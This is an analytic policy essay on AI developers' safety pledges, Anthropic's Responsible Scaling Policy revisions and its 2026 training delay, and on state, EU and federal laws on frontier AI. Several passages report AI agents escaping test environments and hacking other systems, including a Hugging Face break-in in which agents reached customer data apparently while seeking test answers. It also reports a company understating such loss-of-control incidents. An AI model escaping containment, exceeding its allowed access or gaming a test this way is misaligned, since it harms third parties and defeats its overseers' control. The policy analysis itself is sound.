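Anthropic had set the highest standard, so its retreat attracted the most attention. The first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023), was a "public commitment to a concrete framework" of AI Safety Levels, each a set of precautions that had to be ready before models became dangerous enough to need them. Anthropic acknowledged in its launch announcement that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary halt to training if the precautions fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, published around the same time, used stronger language, describing "our commitment to pause". When people later disagreed about whether the company had broken its word, each side could quote an official text.

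Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always had an exception that let the company loosen its restrictions, which Williams and Freund trace through the policy's versions in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In 2023 Anthropic could use it only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, six months before OpenAI adopted a similar exception, Anthropic could also use it if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent precautions.

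Companies sometimes made smaller revisions soon after a problem. In its public log, Anthropic (2026) recounts that in 2024 it finished one round of safety tests three days late, left some basic techniques out of other rounds, and then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. The company said the short interval had led to rushed tests, which is plausible, and few companies would have disclosed a three-day delay. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

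Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, a major rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this commitment. Anthropic now divides its measures into plans it will carry out whatever its rivals do and recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It moved protection strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing its models to the recommendations.

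Anthropic would still delay a model if it had clear evidence that it was well ahead of everyone else. It would also do so if it had strong evidence that all its leading competitors could show they had contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case it must match them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies. It also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a "roadmap" of safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments".

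The timing gave critics some grounds for complaint, because Anthropic replaced the old rule just as it was about to become burdensome. On 10 February, the company wrote in its log that it was "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached one threshold, the ability to do the work of a junior AI researcher. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to publish a case that it had reduced the risks of misaligned models to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the obligation two weeks later. This doesn't prove bad faith, because Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model on the same day as the log entry.

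No official penalised the change. S.B. 53's duty to follow a published framework did not help, because Anthropic uses a separate document to comply with that law. The change scores 0, although later versions of the policy restored some outside scrutiny. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, has been able to request an external review of the risk reports and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, is the fourth revision since the rewrite.

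### Does one company's restraint achieve anything?

Anthropic argues in its defence that the total danger depends on every developer. If it paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Firstpost reported that Anthropic told Business Insider it had changed the policy because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Later in 2026, the company argued that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating any wider deliberation. Downes (2026) quotes this passage at second hand in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

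A reader's comment under StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, puts rough numbers on this reasoning. Suppose advanced AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if a careful company leads and 60 percent if a less careful one does. Stopping alone then costs 20 percentage points. The sum leaves out the possibility that a pause would change what everyone else does. If a pause had a chance q of leading to rules for the whole industry, and those rules raised the odds to 95 percent, stopping would be better when

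0.95q + 0.60(1 − q) > 0.80,

which requires q to be above 57 percent. That is a lot to expect from one company's gesture. But if the less careful rivals would manage 75 percent rather than 60, q needs to be only 25 percent. The defence therefore depends heavily on how much safer the company is than its rivals, and the company making the argument is not a neutral judge of that.

Williams and Freund argued that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have prompted governments to act. They thought a report in which the company admits to an unacceptable risk but justifies releasing the model anyway would not have the same effect. They also pointed out that if the problem is competition, Anthropic should, by its own logic, campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals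 moved ahead, "has not yet arisen".

On balance, they still came to accept the change. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and keeping the promise would have left the company under the pressure Karnofsky described. Legislators learn more from an honest statement of a weak policy than from an impressive policy that the company will drop under pressure. This is a good argument for candour in 2026, but also a reason to think the earlier promise misled people.

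The opposing worry is that each retreat makes the next one easier. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors who pay for enormous training runs will not tolerate limits on returns. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the rewrite, Mowshowitz reported that some observers now considered all such promises worthless and asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't.

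The sequence fits this worry. Anthropic broadened its exception in October 2024, Google made its framework conditional in February 2025, OpenAI followed in April, and Anthropic then gave up its pause commitment. But all three companies faced the same competition, and each might have weakened its policy even if the others had kept theirs. The evidence of imitation would be stronger if a company had defended its change by citing another company's policy, and not just another company's speed.

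Anthropic has also kept some of its less binding promises. It aimed to develop, by January 2027, an internal method of attacking its own safeguards that was at least as effective as using the outsiders it pays to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, although the company both set the goal and judged the result.

### The delay of November 2026

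On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic's critics had said a company under competitive pressure would not do this. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from a vast amount of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matches what people intend. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models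 to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

Before the November delay, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training in the late summer after their agents took harmful actions outside their tests. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited these pauses to a letter from employees, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,386 signatories had warned that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. By contrast, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the November delay.

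The benefit of the six-week delay may be small. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, wrote in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the group's model showed the delay postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thought was a slight underestimate. The effect is this small because Anthropic stopped only the pretraining run, and its researchers can continue experiments using the models they already have.

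Lifland thought another of Amodei's measures more useful. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research into making AI more capable. If it did this throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, the full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. That estimate used the AI Futures Project's model too, so it is not an independent check. The mathematician Olle Häggström still found the offer hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

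These forecasts estimate when dangerous capabilities will arrive, not how well Anthropic will have prepared for them. Six extra weeks of security work could be worthwhile even if the capabilities arrive almost as soon, but outsiders can't easily observe that benefit. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause, which is probably right if employees feel safe enough to do so.

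The delay weakens the claim that investors will not tolerate restraint. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. They had been trading for less than two weeks and may have risen for other reasons, but shareholders evidently did not panic. But Amodei still opposes a general pause, and a six-week delay is much shorter than the old policy could have required.

The delay also came nine months after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, so a company that withdraws a promise may still do some of what it promised. Since April, Anthropic has stated explicitly in its policy that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. But nobody outside the company could have required this delay, and a rival deciding whether to slow down can't count on Anthropic to delay again.

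### Existing law and new law

The table separates what companies did themselves from what officials did. The scores in the last two columns use the outcome scale.

| Episode | The company's own response | Existing law | New law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ethics council, 2019 | Vague promise to seek other advice | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI's board crisis, 2023 | New directors | 3, two years later and only because OpenAI needed consent | 0 |
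| OpenAI's computing pledge, 2024 | A vaguer pledge | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Dropped the clauses | 0: a complaint to the SEC, with no known penalty | 2, through S.B. 53, which had other causes too |
| Google's weapons pledge, 2025 | Looser principles | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI's clause about rivals, 2025 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic's pause commitment, 2026 | More reporting, weaker limits | 0 | 0 |
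| OpenAI's dismissals, 2026 | Denied that safety was the reason | Too early | Too early |

The exit agreements were probably easier to legislate about than the other failures. They had identifiable victims, and legislators could draw on whistleblower laws that already protect workers in other industries. OpenAI also did not try to defend the agreements. A company can blame competition for loosening a safety policy, but competition hardly explains a threat to take a former employee's shares.

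OpenAI's restructuring gave officials a different kind of opening because the company needed their consent. Companies don't need that consent to rewrite a safety policy. Anthropic needed only its board's approval, after consulting the trust, to drop the pause commitment.

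## From pledge to law: California, New York and the European Union

No law required Anthropic to keep its pause commitment, but legislators have turned other parts of AI companies' pledges into legal duties. Legislators in California and New York mainly enacted the promises that companies found easiest to keep. California's governor took up stronger measures only after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

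### A veto, then a smaller law

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced S.B. 1047 in February 2024. It would have made the developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train write a safety protocol, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and keep the ability to shut a model down completely. They would also have had to hire outside auditors every year, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. Wiener argued that the bill only required the large laboratories to test their models for catastrophic risks, as they had already promised to do, but OpenAI opposed it.

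Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than their use, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. He did not base the veto on whether companies were keeping their promises. *California’s SB 53*, by the privacy and technology think tank FPF, reports that Newsom wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The experts he then convened published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. They recommended more disclosure, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and outside checks.

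Wiener rewrote a smaller bill, S.B. 53, based on that advice in July 2025. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earn more than $500 million a year. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, in the words of a 2026 analysis by the California State Assembly. It must also publish a report with each new model and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

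S.B. 53 left out the shutdown duty in S.B. 1047. FPF notes that critics had called the duty technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Lawmakers also dropped the yearly audits. In July 2025 the California State Assembly's analysts wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for companies' safety plans, and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. In principle, a company could comply by explaining that it does little to manage them.

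### The first alleged breach

The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, in early 2026, was an early test of S.B. 53, which requires a company to follow its published framework. If OpenAI had released a model without the safeguards in its own framework before January, it would only have broken a promise. Under the new law, such a release was potentially a violation.

The attorney general has not announced a penalty over the complaint. Officials may have found no breach, or they may have doubted that they could win a case, since OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and claimed to know best what it meant. A state that enforces commitments a company wrote itself has to argue with the company about their meaning. If OpenAI had disliked the safeguard, it could also have rewritten the passage beforehand and published a justification within thirty days.

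S.B. 53 also had a gap that mattered more by the summer. Its definition of a critical safety incident covered a loss of control over a model only if someone died or was injured. It also covered a model deceiving its developer, but only outside tests designed to provoke deception, and only if the deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. AI agents could therefore break into another company's computers without clearly triggering a duty to report. Outsiders can't easily find out what OpenAI reported, because California exempted incident reports from its public records law.

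### What California has enacted and what it has proposed

Newsom signed two more bills on 9 September 2026. S.B. 813 lets the state certify independent verification organisations, which are private bodies with the expertise to assess the safety of AI models. A.B. 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The two laws mostly regulate the auditors, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) calls them "new audit requirements". Nine days later Newsom was still asking officials whether the state should require large developers to use independent verification organisations, which suggests that it did not already do so.

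He asked it in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order gives officials until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations and until 1 December 2027 to complete the first steps on auditors. It also asked them for advice, by 16 November, on four changes to the law. Developers might have to:

- let verification organisations work inside their laboratories;
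- have their safety frameworks and risk assessments independently verified;
- build a "kill switch" and have outsiders keep testing it;
- report a wider range of incidents in which they lose control of a model.

The resulting report came out on 18 November and went further. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, replacing those the companies write themselves. Independent testers would check models during training, development and release. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Four outside experts advised on the report, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI regulation, and Alondra Nelson,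 a former acting head of the White House science office.

None of these recommendations has legal force. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide what happens to them.

| Measure in California | Status in early December 2026 | Outcome scale |
|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks, model reports, incident reports | Law, in force since January 2026 | 2 |
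| Certified verification organisations and registered auditors | Law, but officials are still preparing the rules | 2, because no developer has to hire one |
| State-set standards and compulsory outside testing | Proposal | 3 if enacted |
| Emergency shutdown orders and caps on self-improvement | Proposal | 4 if enacted |

A shutdown order would work best on models that run only on the developer's computers. The state could not use it to recall a model that people had already downloaded, so part of the objection to S.B. 1047 still applies.

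### New York's retreat

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation praised this approach in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that it would give the public recourse against companies that failed to protect them.

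That comparison was out of date within about a month. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition. The amended act largely follows California's approach and requires the largest developers to publish a framework. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. New York's act is still stronger than California's in a few ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with the usual 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The act takes effect in January 2027 and scores 2.

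Illinois has gone further than either state. Governor JB Pritzker signed a law in July 2026 that requires major developers to undergo an independent audit every year.

### The European route

European officials did not wait to see whether American companies kept their pledges. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and by 2023 legislators were adding duties for general-purpose models. The most serious attempt to replace law with pledges came in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed governing these models through codes of conduct, initially without sanctions. This was close to forestalling, except that the proposal came from governments rather than companies. The European Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding rules, and the act became law in 2024.

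The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, to reduce any "systemic" risks, to protect the models against theft and to report serious incidents. These duties are presumed to apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with companies and campaigners and published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses still has to show that it complies with the act. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Mistral signed, although it had published nothing for the Seoul deadline.

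The code borrows heavily from the earlier pledges. Signatories must write a safety framework, define levels of risk and go ahead with a model only if they judge the risk acceptable, much as companies promised in Seoul. But they send the full framework to the Commission and have to publish only a summary, and only when that is needed to assess or reduce risk. The public could therefore see less than it did under the pledge, although the Commission sees more.

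| Earlier promise | California, S.B. 53 | New York, as amended | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Compulsory | Compulsory | Goes to the Commission, with a summary for the public in some cases |
| Test models for dangerous behaviour (White House) | Must disclose its approach | Similar to California's | Compulsory |
| Protect model weights (White House) | Must disclose its approach | Similar to California's | Compulsory |
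| Withhold a model whose risks are intolerable (Seoul) | Only if the company's own framework requires it | A related ban dropped before signing | In the code, with limits the company proposes |

CSIS found that safety frameworks, the publication of those frameworks, and risk assessments recur across American state bills and international rules. Companies had already accepted these measures in principle. California and New York did not turn the hardest Seoul promise, to withhold a dangerous model, into a general legal duty.

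The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale or have it withdrawn, and fine a company up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act therefore scores 4 for models on the market. The pledges contributed little to that score, but they supplied much of the code's content.

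Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers thought the act did not cover such testing, because it exempts research and development before a model goes on sale. If they are right, the Commission could take a model off the European market but could do nothing about the experiment in which its agents escaped.

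### Broken pledges or rogue agents

The incident that most alarmed Californian officials began during a test of how well OpenAI's agents could hack. The agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July 2026. Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets, apparently while looking for the answers to the test. By September, other escapes by OpenAI and Anthropic agents had become public.

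| Date | Broken pledges and incidents | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| February to July 2025 | Signatories miss the Seoul deadline; Google and xAI fall short on safety reports | Wiener adds safety frameworks to S.B. 53; New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| September to December 2025 | Missing frameworks remain missing | Newsom signs S.B. 53; Hochul signs a weaker RAISE Act |
| February 2026 | OpenAI allegedly breaches its framework; Anthropic drops its pause commitment | No known penalty or new law |
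| July 2026 | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in | Pritzker signs Illinois's audit law |
| September 2026 | More agent incidents are public | Newsom signs the auditor laws and orders advice on a kill switch |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's handling of the incidents is under investigation | California sues OpenAI and publishes its proposals |

S.B. 53 only weakly passes the timing test. Wiener added the duty to publish a framework five months after the Seoul deadline, when the lapses by Google and xAI were recent. But S.B. 1047 had contained a similar duty since early 2024, before the Seoul pledge existed. The missed deadline therefore cannot have inspired the idea, though it may have strengthened the case for it.

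The findings at the start of the act also provide some evidence of lawmakers' reasons. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature cited the experts' report and testimony at hearings, which it said reflected "advances in AI model capabilities that could pose potential catastrophic risk". It also noted that major developers had voluntarily made published frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. This is the closest these legislators came to citing a broken pledge. They described uneven reporting, for which compulsory reporting is a fitting remedy, and did not accuse any company of going back on its word. Broken pledges therefore help explain S.B. 53, along with rising capabilities and a bill that had been waiting since the veto.

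Newsom gave different reasons in September 2026. When he signed the auditor bills, he referred to "concerns raised in recent incidents". In the order nine days later, he cited apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons, and agents that had worked, "in some instances undetected for months, to hack other companies". He also mentioned calls from industry leaders for a slower pace and stricter rules. He did not mention the Seoul deadline, the missing safety reports or Anthropic's abandoned pause.

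Newsom is also the best available comparison, since he considered the same measure twice. He rejected a kill switch in September 2024. Over the next 22 months, companies missed deadlines and weakened policies, and the strongest frontier AI law he signed was a disclosure law. Less than two months after the break-in became public, he ordered officials to study a kill switch. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, attributes this "change of tune" to growing public alarm. Because Newsom had opposed the measure, his citing the incidents as a reason for changing sides is stronger evidence than a citation by someone who had always wanted the law.

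However, Kuang reports that in the same weeks a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could "kill all humans", and that several industry leaders endorsed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. The incidents probably contributed to both the resignation and the endorsements, but these also added pressure of their own. Newsom has so far ordered advice but has not signed a law that contains a kill switch.

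The incidents are a weaker explanation for the audit requirements. Senator Jerry McNerney's S.B. 813 and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's A.B. 1405 both dated from early 2025, so the break-in cannot have prompted them, though it may have helped them through the last weeks of the session. Illinois's legislature normally finishes its main session by the end of May, so it almost certainly approved compulsory audits before anyone outside OpenAI and Hugging Face knew about the attack. Pritzker explained the law by saying that AI was becoming more powerful and the federal government was unwilling to step in.

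The dates suggest that broken pledges helped produce disclosure laws, while the incidents put emergency powers back on the agenda. Audits came somewhere between the two, and growing capabilities are a more likely cause of them than either the pledges or the incidents. As focusing events, the incidents had the advantages of being sudden and having an identifiable victim. Reformers could also draw on S.B. 1047, just as senators after Enron could draw on the limits on consulting that the SEC had abandoned.

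### When a promise becomes evidence of deception

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. The California Department of Justice's announcement of the case, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), argued that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. Bonta did not need a new AI law to sue. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which protects rights shared by a whole community.

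A deception claim can give a voluntary promise some legal weight. OpenAI did not have to describe its safety practices, but a court could penalise it if its descriptions were misleading. Bonta alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. He also calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem every major laboratory had identified. Pusateri also said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident. Other companies' failures would not make a misleading statement true, but the reports and stronger safeguards may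 count in OpenAI's favour when a judge considers what to order.

The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a broken promise, so Bonta could lose the argument about deception and still persuade a court that OpenAI's experiments endangered the public.

The fines could be small. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its business. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. The court could count many more violations if it found that OpenAI had misled the public repeatedly. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and wants a judge to order it to change its practices. Such an order could hold OpenAI to standards that no California statute yet imposes, but it would apply to only one company and would probably come after years of litigation. The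 suit has no score on the outcome scale until a court rules.

Suits like this could also make companies less candid. A company that publishes specific claims about its safeguards gives prosecutors something to disprove, so its lawyers may advise it to publish less. S.B. 53 limits that response by requiring the largest developers to publish a framework, though it can't make them write a demanding one.

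At least eight states had already sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot hurts children and deceives adults. Those suits are more about harm to users than about the safety pledges, but they show that states can act against AI companies without waiting for a frontier AI law.

### OpenAI changes its position

OpenAI opposed S.B. 1047 in 2024. By September 2026 it was asking for compulsory national rules, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, called for common protocols for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, clear incident-reporting rules, and monitoring for models that act against their developers' intentions. Developers would have to give prompt written notice when a model got around its security controls, and models would have to pass an alignment evaluation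 before release. OpenAI also backed four California bills, including the two on auditors, and said it had tried to work through the states to build a national baseline that Congress could later adopt. Stanciuc adds that the company had already pushed to toughen S.B. 53, which it originally opposed.

One explanation is that OpenAI learned from its own failure. The company wrote in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its investigations of the Hugging Face incident and others showed why the whole industry needed stronger standards. Some of the company's requests closely match the incident, particularly the duty to give notice when a model circumvents its controls.

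Self-interest would explain the change just as well. OpenAI had to spend heavily on monitoring after the break-in, and a law would make its rivals spend too. A large company can also afford audits more easily than a small one. In the forestalling game, outside checks may also be the least demanding offer still open to a company that people no longer trust.

Lehane's proposal does not request the strongest powers that California proposed two months later. Stanciuc's account of it mentions no state power to order a shutdown and no cap on self-improvement. If OpenAI hoped moderate laws would satisfy officials, it was disappointed, at least at first. Within nine days, Newsom signed two of the bills OpenAI supported and asked for advice on much stricter measures. OpenAI has since said it will publish proposals on pacing AI development, so its position may still be changing.

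OpenAI's public endorsement probably came too late to decide the outcome of the auditor bills, because the legislature had already passed them. It may matter more in Congress, where opponents of regulation have often argued that rules would cripple American companies. That argument is harder to make when one of the largest of them is asking for rules. But the federal government still relies on promises such as the White House accord of September 2026, and Senate bills have stalled.

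### Laws built on company promises

The main criticism of S.B. 53 is that it requires a company to follow its own framework but doesn't require the framework to be good. Even if California perfectly enforced one of the weak frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded, the company would only have to do what it had chosen to write down. Fines may even make the documents weaker, as Gallagher's complaint about Anthropic's thin compliance document suggests.

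ARI also objects that S.B. 53 is hard to update. A state agency must report each year on whether the law is out of date, but it can only advise the legislature. FPF notes that an earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general write rules. ARI wants a federal regulator to set minimum standards, which could start from the best practices in companies' voluntary commitments. The regulator could then make the industry's strongest pledge the standard for every company, instead of holding each company to its own pledges as S.B. 53 does.

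Supporters reply that nothing stronger could have passed. Newsom had vetoed S.B. 1047, New York's legislators had to give up their ban to get a signature, and CSIS found the same pattern among strict proposals elsewhere. On this view, critics should compare S.B. 53 with no law rather than an ideal one. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law's approach in *Trust but Verify*. They argue that policymakers who act too early may entrench bad rules and those who wait may leave people exposed, so it makes sense to begin by making companies produce evidence. They call the law "a critical first step" and expect California to strengthen it. Some contributors were partly judging their own idea. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, for example, had helped lead the 2025 expert report behind the law, and has since joined Anthropic.

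The evidence for this reply is good for California in 2025 but weaker elsewhere. The European Union had already enacted binding duties in 2024, and Illinois adopted compulsory audits a year after California's S.B. 53. California's example may have made that easier, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues report that S.B. 53 inspired similar frameworks in Illinois and New York. If California's example did help, a weak law made a stronger one more likely. The opposite may have happened with privacy, where Congress protected children and then left adults without a general law.

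The evidence that changed Newsom's mind came from the companies' announcement of the break-in, not from S.B. 53, whose definition of an incident was too narrow to clearly cover the break-in. But having a definition in law gave officials something specific to correct, and Newsom asked them in his order to extend it to "recently reported incidents". The law's failure led to a proposed fix within the law's first year, faster than any broken pledge had.

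The November report's proposal for state-set standards would address this problem directly, whereas audits against a company's own framework would not solve it. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). He has good reason to hurry if Coffee is right about how public anger fades after a crisis, because the Hugging Face break-in will be almost six months old by then.

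## From pledge to new pledge: the United States federal government

The federal government responded to the incidents of 2026 with another pledge. It had briefly placed a legal duty on frontier developers after the White House commitments of 2023, but had then withdrawn it. By the end of 2026 it was relying on six companies' promises to have their safety controls audited.

### An order that lasted less than fifteen months

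President Biden made parts of the 2023 pledge mandatory that October. His *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations had to tell the government, explain how they protected the model's weights and hand over their red-teaming results. The public could not see these reports, but reporting was compulsory, so the order scores 2 on the outcome scale.

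President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised the repeal on the grounds that the order hindered innovation, so the repeal had little to do with the companies' record on their pledges. The administration published its AI Action Plan in July. According to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), Trump issued three orders with the plan, on politically neutral language models for federal agencies, faster construction of data centres and AI exports. None restored the reporting duty.

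In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court, threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept burdensome ones, and called for a federal law to override them. A president cannot cancel state laws by order, and Congress had already declined to block them when the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The December order scores 0 because it was meant to weaken existing rules and put nothing in their place. Illinois and California still passed new AI laws in 2026.

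The administration did support some new duties. In its policy framework, the White House (2026) recommended that Congress require AI services to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm if minors are likely to use the services. Children were also the easiest group for Congress to protect when it considered online privacy in 1998.

### A testing arrangement nobody could read

After Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in April 2026, the White House prepared an order on reviewing advanced models before release. It cancelled the signing ceremony on 21 May. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, had reportedly warned that even voluntary review could become a licensing system. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

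Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) describes its goals as promoting innovation, reducing burdensome regulation and protecting computer systems from attack. Testing remained voluntary. By early August, according to a personal blog (Goryachev, 2026), officials had agreed on a framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI under which the government could test models up to 30 days before release.

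The administration kept the framework confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (9 September 2026), advocates who praised the administration's general approach still urged Trump to publish the framework. Some test methods may need to stay secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them. But unless the terms are public, outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken them, so the framework can't produce the kind of visible failure that might lead to a law.

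### The accord of September 2026

Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia sent their chief executives, Dario Amodei, Sundar Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and xAI's founder, Elon Musk, signed for their companies. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text, which is formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It describes four layers of checks:

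- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that it does not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from everyone else.

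This closely resembles how public companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of the board. Since 2002, though, the accounting firm has had to answer to a federal regulator that can bar it from the work. No equivalent regulator would oversee the AI auditors. They would assess whether the controls were "operating as intended", and because each company decides what it intends, an auditor could truthfully report that weak controls met that standard.

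The accord's wording is softer than some news reports suggested. Webindia123 writes that the document "mandates" the four layers, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that companies "should" establish them and that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The closing lines are firmer, because the signatories declare themselves committed to the measures whether or not a law requires them.

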